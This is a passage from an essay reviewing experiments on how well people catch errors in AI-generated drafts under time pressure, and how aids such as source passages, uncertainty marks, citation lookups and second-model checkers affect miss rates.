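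Even reviewers who often follow wrong advice can be more accurate with an AI than without one. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Suppose they would have rated 60% correctly on their own, a figure the experiment didn't measure. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, the AI improves their accuracy when 79.7*p* + 19.8(1 − *p*) > 60, so *p* must be above about 67%. If 95% of suggestions were right, their accuracy would rise to about 77%.

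That calculation assumes that radiologists would respond to wrong suggestions the same way no matter how rare those suggestions became, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious. A higher average matters less if the remaining errors include a missed cancer that the radiologist would have found alone.

Doing some of the work before seeing the AI's version may preserve more of that independent judgement. Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. They already had their own notes to compare with the drafts, as Liu's more careful participants had their outlines.

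## Experiments that limit or vary the time for checking

There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects people who check AI output, because only a few experiments have varied how long people have to work with an AI's advice. The most relevant one used a simple program that recommended medicines for imaginary aliens. Another used a language model, but no false claims turned up in the model's answers during testing, so participants probably had little to catch. The rest of the evidence comes from older psychology experiments without AI, a handful of interviews and the records of one software firm.

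### Statements marked as false

The oldest of these experiments tested a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes held that people can understand a claim before deciding whether to believe it. Spinoza held that understanding a claim includes believing it, and that rejecting it is a second step. If Spinoza was right and the second step takes effort, hurried readers should go on believing statements they know to be false.

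*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) reports three experiments on this idea. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) describes the first. People acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Half the readers also had to watch for the digit 5 while the false statements crossed the screen. The false statements influenced these distracted readers' judgments more, and the distracted readers later remembered more of them as true. Their memory for the true statements was no worse than the other group's.

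The second experiment also used distraction. Only the third used time pressure. In it, readers saw false information about a college student and then rated the student's likeability. Hurried readers tended to believe the false information and use it in their ratings.

In an earlier study, *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) showed people statements and told them which were false, but sometimes interrupted them. In one experiment, the statements gave supposed meanings of Hopi words, and the interruption was a tone that people had to respond to. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) reports that people correctly recalled 55% of the false statements as false without an interruption, but only 35% with one. For true statements, the figures were 55% and 58%.

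In all these experiments, a colour or a word marked the false statements. A reviewer of an AI draft must find the false claims without such labels. The results therefore apply more to what happens after a reviewer notices a problem than to whether the reviewer notices it. Someone who marks a figure as doubtful on page two and then hurries to the conclusion may still let that figure affect their view of the whole report.

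Later experiments suggest that belief isn't automatic. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students faces with statements about each person, and found that interruptions harmed memory for false statements only when learning they were false was uninformative. Learning that someone doesn't own a television is informative because most people own one, while learning that someone doesn't drink tea for breakfast is much less informative. The researchers suggest that people remember an informative falsehood as a fact, such as "no television", without needing a separate "false" label. An invented court decision may be harder to remember as false, because learning that it doesn't exist leaves no other fact to remember in its place.

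Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found that people seemed to believe statements automatically when they had to judge them true or false, but not when they could say they were undecided. A review form with only "approve" and "reject" might therefore encourage hurried reviewers to approve claims they haven't checked. A third option, "not verified", would let them record that they haven't checked a claim.

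Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's account involved fictitious facts, for example about an imaginary animal called a "glark", so readers couldn't have known anything that contradicted them. An oncologist who reads that a common drug cures most lung cancers can draw on plenty of knowledge that contradicts the claim, even in a hurry. But the same oncologist probably knows nothing that contradicts a wrong dropout figure from a small trial, which is the kind of detail that models tend to get wrong.

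Another challenge is evidence that unhurried readers also fall for statements marked as false. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein first played 74 students recordings in which one voice read the true statements and another read the false ones. They then closely repeated the original crime-report experiment with 43 students. In both experiments, the false statements influenced judgments about as much without distraction as with it. They suggest that distraction might no longer have mattered because of small changes to the materials, or because the students were more used to multitasking. They also expected the bias to be weaker when people read separate statements instead of a connected story, and a fourth experiment supported this. Reviewers might therefore do better with a list of claims extracted from a memo than with the memo itself.

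In *Is justice blind or myopic?* (2020), the same three researchers reported that evidence marked as false also affected the decisions of professional judges. They didn't vary the time available, but the result gives reason to doubt that professional training and an unhurried schedule would remove the problem.

### AI advice before or after a person's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested people who had advice from an AI under time pressure. Members of the public played doctors treating sick aliens. For each patient, they saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing among several medicines. The best medicine earned one point, a correct but second-best medicine half a point, and a wrong one nothing.

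One group of participants worked alone. A second group saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation before answering, and a third answered first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. A fourth group got a random mix of the three arrangements. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers set these rates and did not use a language model.

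The experiment used two on-screen timers to create time pressure. One counted down the time left in the session. The other counted down from 60 seconds for each patient, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers. Participants could keep working on a patient after the 60 seconds ran out.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. The table shows the results without timers, then with them. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted.

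| | Average score | Seconds per patient | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice before answering, a statistically significant increase. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller and only marginally significant. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other group but also adopted more of the bad recommendations.

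This barely changed average scores. Only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so an 18-point rise in over-reliance affected about seven patients in 100, and half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point. Time pressure hurt people without AI more, lowering their average score by 15 points. Under time pressure, people with an unreliable AI scored 74%, compared with 51% for people working alone.

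The rate of over-reliance rose by less than half, but the number of flawed recommendations people adopted more than doubled because they also treated more patients in the same time. In 20 minutes, someone who spends 76 seconds on each patient treats about 16 patients, sees roughly six flawed recommendations and adopts two or three. Someone who spends 41 seconds on each treats about 29 patients, sees nearly 12 flawed recommendations and adopts about seven. A manager who uses AI to speed up document review could see a similar increase in adopted errors.

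An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues gave a less clear result. The 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people kept hurrying after the timers were removed, which would have hidden the effect, and they designed the larger experiment to avoid this. If the same thing happens at work, reviewers who learn to skim during a busy month may keep skimming after it ends.

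People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without timers. On hard puzzles in the mixed group under time pressure, the half of participants most prone to over-reliance scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half took longer when they had to answer first and were not noticeably more accurate. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that requiring all reviewers to form their own view first would slow some of them down for little benefit.

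Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that the task may not be realistic. The participants weren't experts, and nothing serious depended on their answers. The screen also showed everything they needed to check a recommendation, which they could do in under a minute. Tracing a legal citation or a trial result can take several minutes, so a deadline could well have a larger effect on real reviewers. But on many tasks, current language models are wrong far less often than four times in ten, so reviewers would meet fewer errors.

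### Which answer comes first

Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on an AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time to study the problem didn't consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and having less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it.

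Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers, could explain most of these results. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and a hurried person may stop early. They would then tend to keep the AI's answer if they saw it first, or their own if they answered first, even when the AI was right and they were wrong. The slight rise in over-reliance among Swaroop's participants who answered first doesn't fit this explanation, although the 20 seconds they had to reconsider may have affected them differently from the time limit in Cao's experiment.

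Rastogi and colleagues, whom Swaroop also cites, found that allowing more time reduced anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer seen, and led people to rely more on their own knowledge. Most reviewers of AI drafts see the model's version first, so this finding suggests that a deadline would make them more likely to accept it.

But extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In Levy and colleagues' study of clinical annotation, people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong, yet they were less accurate on those cases than on cases where it was right. They may have sensed an error without being able to work out the right answer.

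### Ten or thirty minutes with a chatbot

A more recent experiment used a real chatbot and a task closer to office work. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the United States to imagine they were city council members. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering a settlement to end the lawsuits against it. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept, using seven documents that included a leaked cost estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical.

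The researchers randomly gave people 10 or 30 minutes for a task that had taken about 20 minutes in a pilot without a limit. They also varied when people could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had access to all seven documents. Essays gained a point for each valid argument, reference to a document or assessment of a source's reliability, and lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. The table shows the average scores, adjusted for differences such as how often people normally used chatbots.

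| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did best if they had the chatbot from the start, but with 30 minutes, those who began alone scored higher. The interaction between the time available and the timing of access was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but the individual comparisons are less certain. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access did significantly better than those with late access, but not significantly better than those with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores between the groups was significant.

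The clearest finding is that the gain from the extra 20 minutes varied with chatbot access. People who never had the chatbot gained 3.0 points, and those who had it only at the end gained 3.9. Those with continuous access gained 1.2 points, and those with early access gained 0.7, which wasn't significant.

Zhi and colleagues looked for the reason in the essays and in records of what people did on screen. With more time, people who began alone added about two arguments that hadn't appeared in any chatbot response they received, and they consulted many more documents while writing. People who had the chatbot from the start added almost no such arguments and consulted few additional documents. Few people pasted the chatbot's text into their essays, so copying doesn't explain much of the difference. The chatbot's first answers may have made people think they had already covered the subject.

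A longer deadline helps reviewers only if they spend the time on the sources. Someone who starts from a finished AI draft may spend an extra 20 minutes polishing it instead. Asking the chatbot for a second opinion at the end seems to have helped somewhat. Among people with 30 minutes, those with late access wrote less one-sided essays than those without a chatbot and made about as many arguments.

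After finishing their essays, participants did a task closer to fact-checking, in which they judged eight statements about the documents, four true and four false. On average across the four groups, they judged about 51% correctly after 10 minutes with the documents and only about 57% after 30. "I don't know" counted as incorrect, so these figures can't be compared directly with guessing. The timing of chatbot access made no significant difference.

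People with continuous access were also worse at judging which documents to trust. In the 30-minute condition, they rated 34% of the sources correctly, compared with 44% for people without a chatbot. Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this result because the differences were small. The groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so the people who did worse apparently didn't realize it.

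The experiment can't show whether hurried people miss more of a model's errors, because the researchers found no case in tests and pilots where the chatbot misrepresented a document or cited the wrong one. If one in ten of its claims were false, the advantage of early access might shrink or disappear. A language model also graded the essays, although it agreed with a researcher about 95% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument.

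### Longer answers take longer to read

Text length can create time pressure even when nobody sets a deadline. In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, Friedman and colleagues found that people rejected more wrong answers of medium length than short or long ones. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, which take about 10 to 38 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute.

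Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate length from reading time. People may have missed errors in long answers because there was more to take in, because they grew tired, or because they gave long answers about as much attention as shorter ones. The researchers suggest limiting response times or recording how long people spend on each answer. The result is also uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the rejection rates overlap (36% to 71% for medium-length answers and 17% to 49% for long ones).

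Long answers may be harder to check only because they take more time, or because the extra detail distracts people. A longer deadline would solve the first problem, but the second would require shorter drafts, so separating the two would be useful in practice.

### Checking during a hackathon

Interviews can suggest what people give up when time runs short, though not how many errors they miss as a result. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four participants from different teams at a 28-hour programming competition in 2025. None of the teams had rules about AI, but all four participants believed they should check its output before using it.

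They couldn't always do so. One student normally asked for code in pieces small enough to review, but had to accept larger ones during the event and later worried about being unable to explain every detail. A software engineer working on an unfamiliar data science problem often couldn't tell whether the AI was doing the right thing, and more time might not have helped. Another participant's team compared one model's output with another's, which is quick but can fail when both models make the same mistake.

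Zhou and colleagues conclude that checking seems to be among the steps most likely to be cut, because it competes with building, fixing and presenting the project. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on four people's recollections of an event where judges rewarded skilful use of AI. Some participants in a Boston University study of warnings, covered in the next section, also blamed a time limit.

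### Twice as much code

Evidence from one workplace, however, suggests that faster work didn't make checking much worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

This evidence is useful because it comes from professionals doing real work over a sustained period. But if the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the number of reversals also doubles, for example from two in 100 changes to four in 200. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has noticed, some of which take a long time to appear, and faults that developers may have fixed with another change.

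The firm also doubled its target for output, but this didn't necessarily halve the time for reviewing each change, because developers may have used the time that AI saved on writing to check more code. The result therefore shows that output can double without a rise in the share of reversals, but not what happens when reviewers have less time for each change.

Code is also easier to check quickly than factual prose. If a model invents a function, the program usually fails when it reaches that line. A team can run hundreds of automatic tests after each change with little attention from a reviewer. A memo that cites an invented court decision produces no error message, so somebody has to look the decision up.

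Even in programming, tests catch only the faults they cover, as the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* showed. The firm's result is therefore most relevant to documents whose claims a computer can check, such as a spreadsheet whose totals must match the accounts, and less relevant to a medical summary or a policy report.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professionals different deadlines for checking realistic AI documents. Such a trial might give lawyers the same 40-claim memo, access to a legal database, and either 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to check it. The memo would need several kinds of planted errors, including a real case described falsely. The researchers would count false alarms as well as missed errors, because hurried lawyers might also flag more true claims.

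A record of which sources each lawyer opened would help explain the results. If lawyers with two hours opened many more sources and caught many more errors, lack of time would be a major cause of missed errors. If they mostly used the extra time to reread the memo, longer deadlines alone would do little good. Testing three or more deadlines would also show whether the benefit of extra time levels off, which Swaroop's and Zhi's comparisons of two conditions can't.

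If a shorter deadline raised the miss rate from 50% to 65%, a trial with one planted error per lawyer would need about 170 lawyers for each deadline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment on doctors' replies to patients had only 20 participants. Planting several errors in each memo would reduce the number of lawyers needed, but it could also make them more alert than in ordinary work, where false claims are rarer.

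## Experiments on aids to checking

Designers have tried to make checking easier by showing reviewers the relevant passage, marking the doubtful parts of an answer, or having software check the answer first. A useful aid lowers the miss rate, or saves time without raising it. Some aids mainly make people trust the AI more, and reviewers who trust it more can still score well on average accuracy because most claims in a typical draft are true.

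### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the United States to check details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The model's own answers had all been correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers people checked.

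One group of 54 people could read the whole article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
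|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Both aids saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who read explanations missed more than twice as many wrong answers as people who read the article. They made up for this in overall accuracy by rarely rejecting a right answer. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, and were as confident in their own judgements as the other groups.

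At these speeds, a person with ten minutes could check about 13 answers using the article, 18 using passages or 24 using explanations. If one of 40 answers were wrong, the chance of catching it would be about 24% with the article, 37% with passages and 24% with explanations. Explanations would let the person check many more answers than the article would, but the higher miss rate would cancel out the benefit.

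The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. A neutral explanation would probably mislead fewer people. The articles were also short, and the analysis left out people who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material, so hurried reviewers at work could do worse with any of the three aids.

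Passages may be less useful for complicated claims, because a passage that can confirm a date may leave out the exception that makes a summary wrong. On answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

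Links to sources can help people who open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about a Go board, then checked a source and found that the model had the board's size wrong. In four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer. Participants chose when to check, so these cases don't show how much links would help people who normally ignore them.

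### Diagrams of reasoning

A different layout can also make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 university students ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Some students read ordinary text. Others could step through highlighted text, lines of simple code or a diagram that linked each calculation to the next. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with the diagram. Accuracy with the other two formats fell in between.

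Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. With only one correct solution, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. But the diagram must have lowered the miss rate, because students missed between 18% and 29% of the errors with text and between 5% and 16% with the diagram, depending on how they did on the correct solution. Students with the diagram also identified the exact faulty step more often (85.2% versus 66.1%), which they could hardly have done by marking everything wrong.

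Students using the diagram took about 58 seconds per solution, compared with 65 for text, but the difference wasn't significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake. A diagram like this is most promising for errors that contradict something on the page, such as a wrong sum in a financial forecast, but it can't reveal that a court decision cited in an argument never happened.

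### Marks of uncertainty

An uncertain model could abstain, or it could answer and show its uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested the second option with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links or search the web.

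One group saw plain answers, and another saw one uncertainty score per answer. A third saw uncertain words shaded in red. The fourth saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim, with a score for each.

| | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 52% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 55% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Shaded words | 57% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
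| Diagram with scores | 52% | 64.6% | 3.96 |

People with the diagram searched the web on 33.9% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 15.7% of those where it was right. The groups with no marks or with shaded words showed no significant difference of this kind. The diagram therefore seems to have prompted people to search more when the AI was wrong, as such an aid should.

However, people with the diagram searched on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people with no marks. On wrong answers, they searched about as often as people with no marks did on all answers. The diagram's main effect was apparently to reduce searches on right answers, not to increase them on wrong ones. Searching less didn't save a significant amount of time.

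None of the marks improved accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often overall, while the diagram and the single score made them less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty scores were often too low when it was wrong, and that the questions were hard even for people who searched. One participant who described checking carefully got only half the questions right. Better uncertainty scores from a newer model might help more, but the display can't make up for low uncertainty scores on wrong answers.

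### Tone and habit

A friendly tone may also make people more likely to accept a chatbot's errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave three right answers and three wrong ones. The chatbot wrote in a neutral style for about half of them, and for the rest it added emojis, a cheerful closing line and the opening "Amazing question!" A browser extension recorded which websites they all visited.

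The warm tone made no significant difference to whether people checked. But when the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it, after adjusting for factors such as trust (*p* = 0.030). Accuracy on those questions didn't fall significantly. The researchers tested many relationships, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. In the meantime, removing the emojis from a drafting tool would do little harm.

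Habit had a stronger influence on checking. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. A search button alone may therefore mostly help people who would have searched anyway.

Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy, partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites disagree. For a question about plant diversity in South America, even a Wikipedia page supported the chatbot's wrong answer. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate on average, but they weren't more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of these tools, so they may simply have been better at finding information.

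### Warnings, rewards and corrections

Warnings are easy to give, but their effects seem narrow. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students significantly more likely to check its summaries, but not its maths. Some students said they already trusted AI with maths, and others said the time limit had reduced how often they checked. The article gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

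People can also become warier of AI in general without becoming better at resisting a particular false claim. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested a warning shown before a misleading AI-generated article. The warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the false information did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it, but someone has to find an error before it can be corrected.

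Scientific American reports that in experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, people deferred less to faulty AI when they received cash for correct answers and learned after each item whether they had been right, though neither measure eliminated the problem. An employer could pay for careful checking, but immediate feedback is harder to provide because somebody would first have to verify the claims.

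### Looking up references

Software can do some of the checking. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free tool that searches three scholarly databases for a reference and scores how closely the records match it. The tool takes seconds and can process a whole list, so it is well suited to catching the wholly invented references found in published papers.

A university teacher can do much the same by hand. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends first searching for variations of the work's title, which exposes most completely invented references. It then recommends comparing the authors, year, journal and page numbers with the database record, to expose references that give false details for a real title.

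Neither step shows whether the source supports the claim, because the software compares a reference with a record, not the draft's sentence with the source's text. *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, which the Delaware brief misdescribed, would pass because it is a real decision. So would the sources cited for most of the hallucinated claims that remained when models answered Fan and colleagues' research questions with web search.

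Lookups also make mistakes about whether a reference exists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined references in survey papers about AI and found that a seriously altered reference could resemble the real one closely enough to count as a minor discrepancy. Comparing authors produced many false alarms, since only six of the 67 references with a similar title but different authors were invented or seriously altered. The comparison missed five other altered references because their titles had changed so much that the search didn't find the original work.

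A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, because databases don't cover every book, report or tribunal decision. A tool should also distinguish references it searched for and didn't find from those it couldn't check, for example because a database failed to respond. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five current tools and found them useful as early warnings, but they sometimes misread the reference list, lacked records or gave inconsistent results.

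Newer software also tries to check whether the cited paper supports the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts each claim with its citation, retrieves the cited paper if it is freely available, finds the relevant passage and gives a verdict with an explanation. Irons and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should read the passage before the verdict. Otherwise, they may accept the verdict as readily as participants accepted the explanations.

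### Asking a second model

A reviewer can also give the draft to another language model. This helps if the second model detects the first one's errors, but both may have learned the same false information. All six chatbots in the ISD audit, for example, gave an outdated answer about Pennsylvania ballots in at least one language.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models by having both judge the same claims. If the models' miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

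*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models check the same claims and each misses 20% of the false ones. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4%. In one set of tests, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models would then miss 9.8% and 8.2%, respectively. Keeping two models from the same family but lowering each one's miss rate to 15% would reduce the shared misses further, to 6.8%.

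Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family, and 8.9% of the time when they came from different families. These figures come from a method that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. A second method of this kind found slightly more shared misses between families than within them. Choosing a checker from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a much better check.

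When Gorbett and colleagues used written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Half the test claims were false, so this isn't the rate to expect in an ordinary draft. If one claim in 40 (2.5%) were false and the models performed the same way, about 1.5% of the claims they both accepted would be false.

Adding more models may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items but provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

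More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different errors when grading research and coding tasks. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding. The errors differed partly because some models were stricter than others. GPT-5.4, for example, sometimes treated optional conditions as requirements.

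These overlaps don't necessarily contradict the other findings. If two models each err on 10% of items with a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong on about 20% of the items that at least one gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be about 5%. A second model can therefore find many errors that the first missed while sharing far more errors with it than chance would predict.

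Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the two reviews by different models didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so using a more capable reviewer may help as much as using a different one. Song couldn't confirm the origin of some records and excluded them.

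The instructions given to a model also affect how many errors it finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on research manuscripts with 145 known errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Neither model found any of the places where the text described a trend in the wrong direction.

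Agreement between models is most useful for deciding which claims to check next. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying the cases where agreement within a panel of models is least reliable and checking those claims against sources. This is safer than accepting a claim because several models agree on it, but it depends on recognising those cases.

### Errors that experts had missed

A model can help a human reviewer even if it misses some errors. In Knauer and colleagues' audit of 28 cancer guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for errors and o4-mini-high then reviewed its findings. In most of the guidelines, the models found substantive errors that human reviewers had missed.

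One error was in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. It could have made a high-risk patient appear low-risk and changed that patient's first treatment. The models also identified one guideline that described a treatment as off-label after regulators had approved that use.

The two models cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and checking their flags took 10 to 15 minutes. This is clearly less work than rereading a long document, but it isn't a full review. Knauer and colleagues didn't search the guidelines exhaustively themselves, so nobody knows how many errors the models missed. The models were also explicitly told to look for errors, but when drafting the lymphoma guideline, one copied an invalid trial number from a published paper without flagging it.

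People had written these guidelines. The models might miss more errors in AI-written text if they tend to make the same errors as the model that wrote it. Still, the results support using models as additional reviewers, particularly for formulas, definitions and inconsistencies that a tired expert may miss.

### Ten minutes with a flagging tool

Suppose again that a reviewer has ten minutes for a report with 40 claims, one of them false, and needs three minutes to trace each claim. Checking three at random gives a 7.5% chance of finding the false one. A tool that flags doubtful claims within seconds could help the reviewer choose which three to check.

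In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination detectors, a language model prompted to find false or unsupported passages flagged at least part of 74.9% of the passages that people had marked. Suppose the reviewer's tool flags 75% of false claims, based on this result, and 10% of true ones, which is an assumption. It would flag about four of the 39 true claims on average, and would usually flag the false one too.

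If the tool flags the false claim, the reviewer has about five flags and time to trace three. Allowing for variation in the number of flags, the reviewer has about a 67% chance of reaching the false claim. Multiplying by the tool's 75% hit rate gives 50%, nearly seven times the chance with random checks. The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the tool if the reviewer picks flags at random and spends any leftover time on unflagged claims.

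| False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Chance of catching the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | No tool | 7.5% |
| 75% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 10% | 64% |
| 75% | 2% | 76% |
| 75% | 30% | 19% |

Reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% helps more than raising the hit rate from 75% to 95%, because the reviewer wastes less time on true claims. A tool that flags almost anything unusual may have a high hit rate but be of little use to a reviewer who has only ten minutes.

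These figures assume that tracing a claim always exposes an error, but Irons and colleagues' participants missed 26% of wrong answers even when they had the whole article. At that rate, the 50% chance would fall to about 37%, and the 7.5% chance to less than 6%.

The hit rate also depends on the kind of error. An existence check would flag nearly every invented case but almost no real case with a false description. A second model might fail to flag the very claim that the first one got wrong. Tracing every claim the 75% tool flags would take about 14 minutes on average, and the tool would still miss the false claim a quarter of the time.
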